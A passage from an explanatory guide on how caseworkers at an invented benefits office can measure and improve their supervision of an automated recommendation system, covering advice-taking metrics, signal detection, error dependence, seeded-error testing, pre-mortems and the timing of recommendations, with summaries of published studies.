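A weight of 0.5 can be too high or too low, depending on the right answer. If the claimant should get €500, the recommendation has led her to overpay by €60 a month. If the claimant should get €620, she has moved too little. The office should therefore calculate the weight separately for right and wrong recommendations, much as Rosbach and colleagues compared their pathologists' use of better and worse AI predictions. A good supervisor gives a high weight to right recommendations and a low weight to wrong ones.

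The formula fails when the advice equals the initial estimate. If the caseworker's own figure is also €620, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, even if she then changes her figure to €600. Very small differences are nearly as troublesome. If she starts at €618, sees €620 and settles on €610, her weight is −8 / 2 = −4, and one such case can distort the average of dozens of ordinary ones. Using the median helps, as does setting in advance the smallest difference the analysis will include.

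Campagner and colleagues give a version of the formula that uses absolute values, so the result is never negative but no longer shows the direction of the change. A caseworker who responds to €620 by moving from €500 down to €440 scores 0.5, the same as one who moves up to €560.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

A catch rate can rise because caseworkers have become better at recognising wrong recommendations, or because they override more recommendations, right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some suspicion and that wrong ones arouse more on average, though some correct ones arouse more than some wrong ones. The caseworker overrides when her suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average suspicion aroused by wrong recommendations and by correct ones. The criterion,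 c, describes where she sets the threshold.

Both come from the hit rate H, here the catch rate, and the false alarm rate F, here the wrong override rate:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. The office's staff have H = 0.60 and F = 0.032, so Z(H) is 0.25 and Z(F) is −1.86, which gives a d′ of 2.11 and a c of 0.80. The positive criterion means they want fairly strong evidence before they override.

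The next table shows what would happen if the staff changed only their threshold, or only their ability to tell right from wrong.

| Staff | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 50) | Right ones overturned (of 950) | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 2.11 | 0.80 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| More suspicious | 2.11 | 0.40 | 37 | 69 | 82 |
| Less suspicious | 2.11 | 1.20 | 22 | 11 | 39 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 2.80 | 0.80 | 36 | 13 | 27 |

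More suspicious staff would catch 7 more errors but send out 32 more wrong decisions in total, because they would be more suspicious of the 950 right recommendations as well as the 50 wrong ones. Better discrimination would catch almost as many errors and nearly halve the number of wrong decisions. The "less suspicious" row shows that an office that judges itself on total errors alone could improve its total by discouraging overrides, even though more of the system's mistakes would reach claimants.

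Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to test how recommendations affect judgement. In an online experiment, 290 people in Britain judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had no help. Others received recommendations that were right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. A final group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

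Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present. Their criterion, which measures how much evidence they required, was lower than the unaided group's by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.21 with a recommendation and the exploration tool, and 0.34 with a recommendation and an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group, but they took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

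Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", though it may not have been harmful. Their statistical model put the baseline criterion at 1.16, already very cautious, so the recommendations moved people towards a neutral threshold. A hit in this experiment meant spotting a theme, not catching an AI error, so the results can't show how many bad recommendations the participants accepted. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest change in sensitivity. Knowledge of the task did not protect people from the shift, but the participants were lay people, and professional supervisors might respond differently. The experiment mainly gives the benefits office a reason to track both kinds of error, since a new screen design could change the balance between them without changing total accuracy.

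### Dependence between the system and its checker

Multiplying the system's and the caseworker's error rates is a valid way to estimate the value of a check only if the system's error does not make the caseworker's error more likely. Dependence is the degree to which it does. Without dependence, if the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the caseworker misses 10% of errors, only 0.5% of cases should go wrong.

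Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes an operator who has to reopen two valves after maintenance and forgets a valve of this type once in 100 times. If the two lapses were independent, he would forget both once in 10,000 times. But if the valves are side by side and forgetting one means forgetting the other, he forgets both once in 100 times, so assuming independence would understate the risk a hundredfold.

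The handbook's method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the equation for each. In the table, N is the basic miss rate, the rate at which caseworkers would miss errors if the system had no effect on them.

| Dependence | Miss rate once the system is wrong | With N = 0.10 | Errors that pass each week (of 50) |
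|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 5 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | about 7 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | about 11 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | about 27 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The same caseworkers, with the same basic ability, would let through 5 errors a week at zero dependence and about 27 at high dependence. With a second checker, about 15 errors a week would still pass if both worked at high dependence, compared with an average of one every two weeks if both worked at zero dependence.

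All five equations have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence (0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1). Yang and Park rearrange the formula to estimate a from observed failures. The office's staff miss 20 of 50 errors, a rate of 0.40. If their basic miss rate, N, is 0.10, then a = (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.33, which is between moderate (1/7) and high (1/2) dependence.

To find the basic miss rate, the office can have caseworkers decide files without a recommendation. Some files are hard for both people and software, perhaps because a payslip is barely legible, and caseworkers would get them wrong even without seeing the system's answer. If the office measures the basic rate on ordinary files, its estimate of dependence will include this shared difficulty. If it uses files that the system got wrong, the estimate will be closer to the effect of seeing the recommendation, which is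 the only part that will respond to a change in how the office presents its recommendations.

The five levels are expert judgements, not measurements of people supervising AI. According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented technical basis for the values and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park's own first estimates come from student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, the degree of dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, but each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them.

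*Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) shows that the equations can also conflict with the laws of probability. If a first event happens 70% of the time and a second only 4%, the second can accompany at most 4 / 70, or 5.7%, of the occurrences of the first, so complete dependence is impossible. THERP also omits negative dependence, in which one failure makes the next less likely. For example, a recommendation to pay €62,000 a month would probably make a caseworker more alert than usual. The table is useful for planning because it shows how much protection the office could lose, but it cannot replace a measured catch rate.

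### Seeded errors

Second readings find errors slowly because most accepted recommendations are right. A seeded error is a case with a known wrong recommendation that the office places in a supervisor's queue to measure the catch rate. The office might copy a closed file, change the identifying details, attach a wrong recommendation and record whether the supervisor corrects it. It must also make sure that the seeded case cannot trigger a letter or payment.

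Airport security calls this method threat image projection. While a screener is working, software inserts the image of a weapon or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the software notifies them that the threat was artificial. If the screener doesn't report it, the software records a miss and notifies them. The airport can continually measure how many of these threats screeners catch during ordinary shifts, and screeners see threats they would otherwise almost never encounter.

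A test with few seeds can make caseworkers look more accurate than they are. If they miss 10% of errors, their chance of catching all 30 seeds in a test is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Catching all 30 is therefore compatible with a true miss rate close to 10%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the office would need 59 seeds without a miss, and to show that it is below 1%, it would need 299.

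Scores for individuals are less precise. A caseworker who catches 60% of errors in the long run has about a 90% chance of catching between 4 and 8 of 10 seeded errors. Ranking staff on these scores would mostly reward luck and give them a strong reason to look for the seeded errors.

Supervisors can learn to recognise seeded files by features unrelated to the planted error. The files might have unusual reference numbers, lack old correspondence, or arrive on the same day each week. Airport screeners may come to recognise the test images if the library is small, and caseworkers can warn each other about a seeded file. Staff then catch more seeds but no more real errors. To make seeds harder to recognise, the office can build them from the system's own past mistakes, use each one only once, and keep the people who create them separate from the people who review files. It can also compare the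 results with second readings of ordinary files. If staff catch 90% of seeds but only 60% of real errors, the seeds are probably recognisable or too easy.

Seeds also make errors more common, which tends to raise the share that people catch. Fifteen seeds a week would raise the number of wrong recommendations in the invented office from 50 to 65, which is probably a minor change. In an office whose system made only 2 errors a week, the same 15 seeds would make errors more than eight times as common, and the measured catch rate might be a poor guide to the rate in weeks without seeds.

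### An acceptance test

The office can run a ten-week test before it relies on caseworkers to catch the system's errors. If it wants to be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than 20% of errors like the seeded ones, it can allow at most 6 misses in 60 seeded errors. A good team whose true miss rate is 10% would fail that test about four times in ten. With 150 seeded errors, the office could allow up to 21 misses, and the same team would pass about 19 times in 20. The current staff, who miss 40%, would miss about 60 of the 150 and clearly fail.

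1. Write down the pass marks for missed errors and wrong overrides, and name someone with the authority to reject the arrangement.
2. Have caseworkers decide a set of files without recommendations, to establish their basic miss rate.
3. Run the normal caseload for ten weeks, with the usual staff and interruptions, and add 15 seeds a week that resemble the system's real errors.
4. Each week, have a second reader check every override and a random 200 acceptances, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.
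5. Approve the arrangement only if staff miss no more than 21 of the 150 seeds, the second readings point to a similar catch rate on real errors, wrong overrides stay within the limit, and the office sends out clearly fewer wrong decisions than the 50 a week it would send with no review.
6. Repeat the test after any major change to the system, the screen or the number of files per caseworker.

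## Running a pre-mortem before the system goes live

The ten-week test shows how caseworkers handle the kinds of error the system already makes, with the staff and workload of those ten weeks. It can't show what will happen when the benefit rules change in April, or after half the experienced caseworkers have left. Someone in the office may have thought of these problems, but the people planning the system will only hear about them if that person speaks up.

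A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it and described it in the article *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). It covers the whole arrangement rather than a caseworker's doubts about a single file. The office should hold it before the ten-week test, because some of the suggested causes can become seeded errors. If someone writes that the system misread a new kind of tenancy agreement, the office can put a few cases with that error in the queue and see whether staff catch it.

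### Why people keep their doubts to themselves

McDermott (2023), of the research organisation MITRE, attended a class on pre-mortems that Klein taught at a conference. Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, people all over the room raised their hands. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but assumed Klein had a reason for them. A caseworker makes the same assumption when she notices a wrong income figure but accepts it because the system might have information she doesn't.

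People stay silent because they feel social pressure, have little time or want to keep the peace. In an ordinary planning meeting, a person who points out a weakness seems to oppose the project. In a pre-mortem, the leader has already declared the project a failure, so the participants' task is to explain why it failed. They can also gain some credit by naming a problem that nobody else has seen.

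One of Klein's examples concerns software for military planners of air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting said in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

### The procedure

The exercise begins with a briefing, because people can't explain the failure of a plan they don't know. At the benefits office, the briefing would cover how many files each caseworker reviews, what she sees on the screen, what happens when she overrides a recommendation and who can halt the system. *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommends that the briefing also cover the first period of operation. It also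 suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. The benefits office could invite an adviser from a charity that helps claimants appeal.

Next, the leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly. In the version that the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* takes from an earlier book by Klein, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball that shows a disaster but not its cause. The leader presents the failure as certain because, if the plan only might fail, people can spend the meeting arguing about how likely that is. People who assume that a plan will work also tend to limit their search for flaws without noticing, according to the National Weather Service.

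Everyone then writes down reasons for the failure, alone and without talking. Klein especially asks for reasons that people would normally leave out as impolitic. At one company, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Silence keeps the most talkative people from setting the direction and protects against anchoring, because nobody's suggestion can become the starting point for everyone else. McDermott allows two minutes for writing and the National Weather Service three. EFCOG allows up to 20 minutes but moves on when fewer than a fifth of the group are still writing.

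The participants then take turns reading out one reason each until their lists are empty, while someone writes every reason where all can see it. Taking turns gives everyone a part in the result. If the first speaker read out a whole list, the others might have little left to add. Klein has the project manager go first, which can show that criticism is welcome. But if the manager offers something harmless, such as a late delivery of computer screens, the others may keep their more awkward reasons to themselves.

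After the session, the project manager goes through the list and changes the plan. The National Weather Service advises dealing with the two or three most serious concerns immediately and holding another meeting for the rest. At EFCOG's sites, the whole group works out responses together, and each person can place three sticky notes on the risks that worry them most. McDermott gives participants two minutes to write what they personally could do to make the failure less likely.

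The last step is to review the list every three or four months. Some of the causes may have begun to appear by then, and a team that has already described them should recognise them sooner. Regular reviews are particularly useful for supervision because new caseworkers will have joined since the original meeting.

A session can take less than half an hour if people only list reasons and personal actions. The pre-mortems that EFCOG reviewed lasted about three hours on average, including the time to agree on responses.

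### The 30% figure

In 1989, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published an experiment on "prospective hindsight", or imagining that a future event has already happened. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people who treated an event as certain produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Advocates of the pre-mortem often claim, based on this figure, that it makes people 30% better at foreseeing problems, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good.

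Klein's article changed the finding, saying that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A person who would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, but the experiment doesn't show whether the extra three were correct. EFCOG repeated the claim as an improvement of up to 30% in identifying risks. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Premortem* misstated it as a "30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes", which would mean that the method usually fails to identify them.

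The original result still gives some support for having the leader declare failure certain. A longer list of reasons is useful if someone sorts it afterwards, since one good reason can justify the meeting. The original result doesn't show how many of the office's future problems will be on the list.

### Confidence in the plan

Several later experiments measured people's confidence. Collins reports that in Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), 178 university students each used one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

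In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence with a much more modest plan: a university gave people five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. In the first experiment, 53 students imagined that the plan had failed, imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Only those who imagined failure lost significantly more confidence than those who did the unrelated task. In the second experiment, with 43 students, group and individual pre-mortems reduced confidence by similar amounts, though the sample was too small to detect a small difference.

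The decision-making website Farnam Street describes a variant of the pre-mortem in which one group explains a disaster and another explains a triumph. The second group may suggest ways to strengthen the plan, but judging by Keysor and colleagues' findings, it would do little to make an overconfident team more cautious.

Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. The students rated plans, but the researchers did not test whether their ratings became more accurate. The rise in confidence after the students proposed solutions is harder to interpret, because they may have improved the plan or may have felt better just because they had written something down. An office manager who feels reassured after a pre-mortem could be in either position, and the seeded errors from the ten-week test are a better guide than that feeling.

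### Longer and better lists of risks

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closest to testing whether a pre-mortem finds the right problems. According to Collins, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either pre-mortems or brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. Risks that scored above 70 on both counted as "quality" risks.

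The pre-mortem teams found more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Because the scenario came from a real project, the panel could go beyond counting reasons and check the lists against "black swan" events, the unforeseen problems that had occurred in the project. The pre-mortem teams identified more of these too. But with four to six people in a team, there were at most 25 teams, and all of them worked on the same torpedo. Gallop's related thesis, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that pre-mortems were superior in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests that the advantage did not extend to every measure.

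A 2017 master's thesis from Michigan Technological University compared pre-mortems with a stronger alternative, worst-case analysis, in which people think through the worst that could happen to a plan. The results were mixed. In one experiment, 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure or solutions people produced. In another, 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who used a pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons. The benefits office might therefore benefit from using both methods, especially if the same few people will attend every meeting.

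Pre-mortems on actual projects have missed some risks. EFCOG examined 39 pre-mortems from the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, which produced 1,232 risks, or about 32 each. Project teams later went through their activities one by one to look for more. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' formal registers, 313 (74%) came from pre-mortems and 112 (26%) from the later reviews. The teams graded the missed risks about as serious as those the pre-mortems had found.

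The 74% figure probably overstates how well the method works. The pre-mortem always came first, so it collected the risks that any method would have found, and the reviewers used the technique themselves. They also counted risks that people had written down, whether or not anything later went wrong. The 26% that the pre-mortem missed is more useful to the office, because it is a reason to follow the pre-mortem with a systematic check of each stage of a claim, from the arrival of the documents to the posting of the letter.

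Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), give the same advice for hazardous settings, where they say a pre-mortem should complement more deliberate methods, not replace them. Their own project is perhaps the closest published case to the benefits office. Their six-person team was designing a tablet that rural libraries would lend to people with little computer experience, to connect them by video with a human tutor. In about an hour and a half, the team ran two pre-mortems and identified 30 possible failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which nobody on the team had considered before.

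Some of the failures had nothing to do with the software. The team realised that it had only worked with librarians who were already enthusiastic about the tutoring programme. Other librarians might make the tablet sound difficult or give borrowers the wrong information, so the team planned a demonstration mode and simple instructions. This is a case report by people who liked the method, with no comparison group, and nobody had yet built the system in which the failures might occur. It does show that a pre-mortem can reveal assumptions about the people around a system as well as faults in the system.

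### Errors and action

Only one of these experiments measured mistakes made while carrying out a plan. In *Premortem light* (2016), small teams of cadets from a university officer-training programme completed six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem before three of them and its usual method of checking plans before the other three. With the pre-mortem, the teams made better plans and fewer errors, showed less fixation, and took no longer overall. The talk that first presented the experiment lists 48 cadets, while the master's thesis lists 52.

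Because each team tried both methods, differences in ability between the teams can't explain the result. But the cadets carried out their own plans within minutes of discussing them and could see at once if something was going wrong. A caseworker might review her first file months after a pre-mortem she did not attend, and may never learn that she approved a wrong refusal.

The evidence on whether people act on what they have imagined is less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems*, a conference poster (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball results, managed fantasy football predictions, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some imagined that they had done badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or skipped the exercise.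 Afterwards, participants could try to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

Those who imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success, and were no more likely to take action. They also put more of the blame on causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, which the researchers call a self-serving bias. That description is fair for someone who attributes a missed health goal to bad luck, but it is less convincing for basketball, where a person at home doesn't control the result.

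The participants worked alone and did not go through the later steps of Klein's procedure, in which a group shares its reasons and a manager changes the plan. The poster is therefore weak evidence against a full pre-mortem, but it is a good argument against stopping once the reasons are listed. McDermott's closing question, which asks what each participant can do personally, seems a sensible response to this problem, though none of these studies tested it.

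No participant in these experiments supervised an automated system, and there seems to be no published experiment on people who do, so it is unknown whether a pre-mortem raises the catch rate. The case for using one at the benefits office rests on results from students, engineers and cadets, and on how little effort it takes.

### A pre-mortem at the benefits office

Suppose eight people meet at the invented office four months before the system goes live, which leaves several weeks for changes before the ten-week test begins. They include caseworkers, managers, the person who handles appeals and the adviser from the charity. The facilitator announces that a year has passed and an audit has found hundreds of wrong refusals, all approved by staff.

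This failure is more plausible than it sounds, as participants can work out from the baseline figures. Staff missed 20 wrong recommendations in the baseline week, which would come to 1,040 over a year. If half of those were refusals, the office would wrongly refuse 520 people. This could still happen on a smaller scale after staff pass the acceptance test, which is meant to show that they miss fewer than 20% of errors. They could pass and still miss nearly 10 a week, which would mean about 260 wrong refusals a year on the same assumption.

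After the group has written, shared and voted, the office might have a table like this one.

| Cause of the failure | Early sign | Change before going live | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pass mark in the acceptance test allowed about 260 wrong refusals a year | None needed, because the arithmetic predicts it | Set a separate and stricter pass mark for refusals | Head of the office |
| The savings limit changed in April and the supplier updated the system three weeks late | Second readers find several errors involving the same rule | Run files with known answers through the system before every rule change, and decide affected claims without it until it gets them right | Policy officer |
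| Payslips arrived after the system had made its recommendation, and nobody ran the case again | Claimants win appeals using documents that were already in the file | Make a new document cancel the old recommendation | Software manager |
| Volunteers took part in the trial, and their colleagues checked less carefully | The team's catch rate on seeded errors falls as more staff join | Include the whole rota in the ten-week test | Team leader |
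| An override took ten minutes and an acceptance one, while managers counted closed files | Staff override less on busy days, although the system makes as many errors | Allow for the extra time when counting closed files | Operations manager |
| People who were wrongly refused rarely appealed | Second readers find more wrong refusals while appeals stay level | Have a second reader check 50 additional accepted refusals a week | Quality manager |

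Every cause in the table is specific enough to act on. "Staff trusted the system too much", which would probably be on most people's lists, only restates the failure. The facilitator should ask what made trusting the system the easy choice, and the answer might be the ten-minute override. McDermott similarly tells participants to go beyond answers such as budget, time or management.

The row about appeals shows why the office needs early signs that don't depend on complaints. If one in twenty wrongly refused people appeals, 260 wrong refusals a year lead to 13 appeals, about one a month. Managers could easily regard that as normal. Second readers see accepted refusals whether or not the claimant objects, so they could notice the problem much sooner.

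The April rule change seems worth keeping in the pre-mortem, even though the office doesn't control it. The Alliance for Decision Education recommends discarding any scenario over which the group has no control, but Bettin and colleagues kept the failures that their team couldn't prevent, such as an outage of the video service, and planned how to detect them and inform users. The benefits office can't stop the legislature from changing the savings limit, but it can stop using the recommendations until the system applies the new one. Asking for a change and an owner in every row also guards against blaming outside causes without planning a response, a tendency that Gandhi and colleagues observed.

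Each owner should be one named person with the authority to make the change. A team leader who owns the problem of late payslips but can't alter the software can only report it. Once the office has decided how large a change in each early sign should count, it can use the signs as triggers for suspending the system or taking other action.

If staff imagine only wrong refusals, they could become too suspicious of the system's recommendations. In the earlier example, greater suspicion alone could raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 a week to 82. The facilitator can therefore run a shorter second round, in which staff imagine that the audit found they had overturned hundreds of correct recommendations. This is also close to the office's present performance, since staff now overturn 30 correct recommendations a week, or 1,560 a year. The causes might include a confusing screen or a caseworker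 who applies a rule that no longer exists.

The office could also imagine that it postponed the system and that the delay caused the disaster, with claimants waiting months for a decision. Klein's company, ShadowBox Training, teaches a variant for balancing risk against inaction, which its *The Power of Pre-mortems* calls the "Double-Barreled" approach. This second round would be useful if the first had produced so many objections that postponement began to look harmless.

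### How a pre-mortem becomes a ritual

An organisation can follow every step of a pre-mortem and still change nothing. Klein thought misuse of the method was common enough among investors that he wrote a paper about it with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*. The three discussed the paper in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the podcast Capital Allocators.

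Pre-mortems are often badly timed. If the office has already signed the contract, announced the date and moved its spare caseworkers to other jobs, participants will know that only small objections are still useful. EFCOG recommends an early session partly because people feel less guilty about naming risks before colleagues have put much work into the plan. But a session can also be too early, because nobody can explain how a plan failed if it has no details yet. Four months before launch is reasonable for the invented office only if the contract still allows it to change the software and postpone the date.

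Leaders can also discourage serious criticism without forbidding it. The National Weather Service notes that teams doing ordinary problem analysis often get a subtle message that nobody should find a showstopper. The same could easily happen in a pre-mortem if the manager softens "the system has failed" to "let's think about possible challenges", or answers each reason as soon as someone reads it out. People will then offer reasons that have ready answers. A facilitator from outside the project can help, and Bettin and colleagues used one.

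Some participants have good reason to fear how others will use the list. Miller and Rosenblum used the exercise on US defence strategies, and their *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017) describes three dangers in government. Internal opponents may present the list as proof that the plan is hopeless, someone may leak it to the press or Congress, and participants may use it to water down the plan or drag out the process in a futile attempt to remove all risk. Because of these dangers, Miller and Rosenblum ran their pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

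Their solution would not suit the benefits office. Without a record, nobody can check whether the owners made their changes, and a caseworker who joins later can't learn what to watch for. A public body that makes decisions about people's income also has a weaker claim to secrecy than a group discussing military strategy. The office could instead record the causes, changes and owners but not who suggested each cause. This protects the caseworker who wrote that managers care only about closed files, as long as the group is large enough that nobody can guess who wrote it.

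The opposite danger is that the office holds the pre-mortem only to have a record of it. A file note that a pre-mortem took place can reassure an auditor, as can a rule that a human reviews every decision, and Green's objection to untested safeguards applies to both. Comparing the plan from before the session with the plan a month later is a more demanding check. If the pass mark, the software and the way managers count files have not changed, the meeting had no effect on the claimants.

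The office can test the list at the review after three or four months. By then, second readers will have found a few dozen real errors that staff missed, and the office can count how many had a cause on the list. If most did not, the next session needs different people, starting with the second readers who found the errors.

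## Deciding when and how the supervisor sees the recommendation

If a pre-mortem leads the office to redesign the caseworkers' screen, it should do so before the ten-week test, which it would otherwise have to repeat. The main choice is when to show the recommendation. The office can show it as soon as a caseworker opens a file, after she has recorded her own decision, or only when she asks for it or her decision differs from it. The office can also keep her judgement and the recommendation separate and combine them by a fixed rule. A caseworker who sees the recommendation early may anchor on it, but one who sees it late may already be attached to her own answer.

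### Recommendation first or own judgement first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two times for showing an AI's assessment to veterinary radiologists. The 19 participants worked at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis, then saw the assessment and could revise their answers.

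The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so findings just above and just below that threshold differed very little except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48% of the findings just above the threshold and 20% of those just below it. Those who diagnosed first reported 40% and 25%. The flag influenced radiologists more when they saw it immediately, which is what anchoring on the AI's output would produce. Most of the effect came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

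Diagnosing first weakened that anchor, but the radiologists then mostly kept their own answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560 judgements, which was about 5% of the judgements that conflicted with the AI's flags. The AI was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its flags from the start and 90% for those who diagnosed first, so the radiologists were probably wrong in many of the conflicts where they kept their own answer.

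Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at findings on which they expected experts to agree. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who made their own diagnosis first were right 94% and 66% of the time. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but with so few participants, the four-point difference when the AI was wrong could easily be chance.

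Both groups took a little over three minutes per image on average. Individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate delay. Compared with the radiologists who committed to an answer first, those who saw the AI's recommendation at once found it more useful and more often wanted a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

A supervisor who agrees with a wrong recommendation may not have anchored on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors carry out 260 simulated consultations. The doctors saw the AI's suggestions throughout some consultations, while in the rest the AI ran in the background without showing them anything. When they could see the suggestions, the doctors more often included the right diagnosis among their three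 best guesses (about 75% of consultations versus 62%), and consultations took 10.7% longer.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations if they could see it and in 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the system. The 38.8% shows how often doctors and the software made the same mistake independently. Hiding the recommendation won't prevent such shared mistakes, for example when a misleading document leads both a caseworker and the system to the same wrong conclusion.

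### Making people think before they see the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision so that people have to think about the case. One way to do this is to ask people for their own answer before they see the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other methods, which made people either press a button to see the advice or wait 30 seconds for it to appear.

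In an online study, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, tried to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. The table shows how often people found it.

| What people saw | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Recommendation and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
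| Recommendation and explanation with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of people who followed a wrong recommendation from 64% to 48%. People subject to it still did much worse than people who had no AI on meals where the AI was wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on meals where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

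The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives the office no reason to prefer one over another. People found them more complex than seeing the advice immediately. Those who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong, so the office shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which they prefer.

People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more on the full task, which included choosing the replacement. But when the AI was wrong, both they and people who enjoy such work less improved by around 20 percentage points at finding the ingredient.

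It is unclear how long these effects last. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most of the evidence comes from single sessions, and warns that people may learn to respond to a repeated prompt without thinking, as they do with security warnings. Workplaces that reward speed give them a reason to do this. After a month, a caseworker might enter "grant" on every file just to reveal the recommendation. The office could detect this by tracking the accuracy of first decisions, since a caseworker who has stopped reading the files will make more mistakes.

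### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested more selective ways of showing advice. In three online experiments, members of the public decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. None of the selective methods improved overall accuracy significantly over showing the advice immediately.

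In one experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's answer, and did so for 26.5% of the pairs. They were more likely to follow advice they had requested than advice they saw automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. When they did not ask, they avoided being misled by wrong answers but also missed the benefit of right ones.

In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. When they requested the score, they followed the AI's answer less often, even when the answer was right, so they seem to have requested it when they already doubted the AI.

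In the last experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. This saves time because people reconsider only the cases where they and the AI disagree. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance, but that people also use less of the correct advice.

In the last experiment, however, people agreed with a wrong answer from the AI more often overall with selective advice (2.82% of all decisions) than when advice was shown at once (2.12%). With selective advice, they gave in to a wrong answer in only 0.9% of decisions, but in another 1.92% their first answer already matched the AI's mistake, so nothing prompted them to look again.

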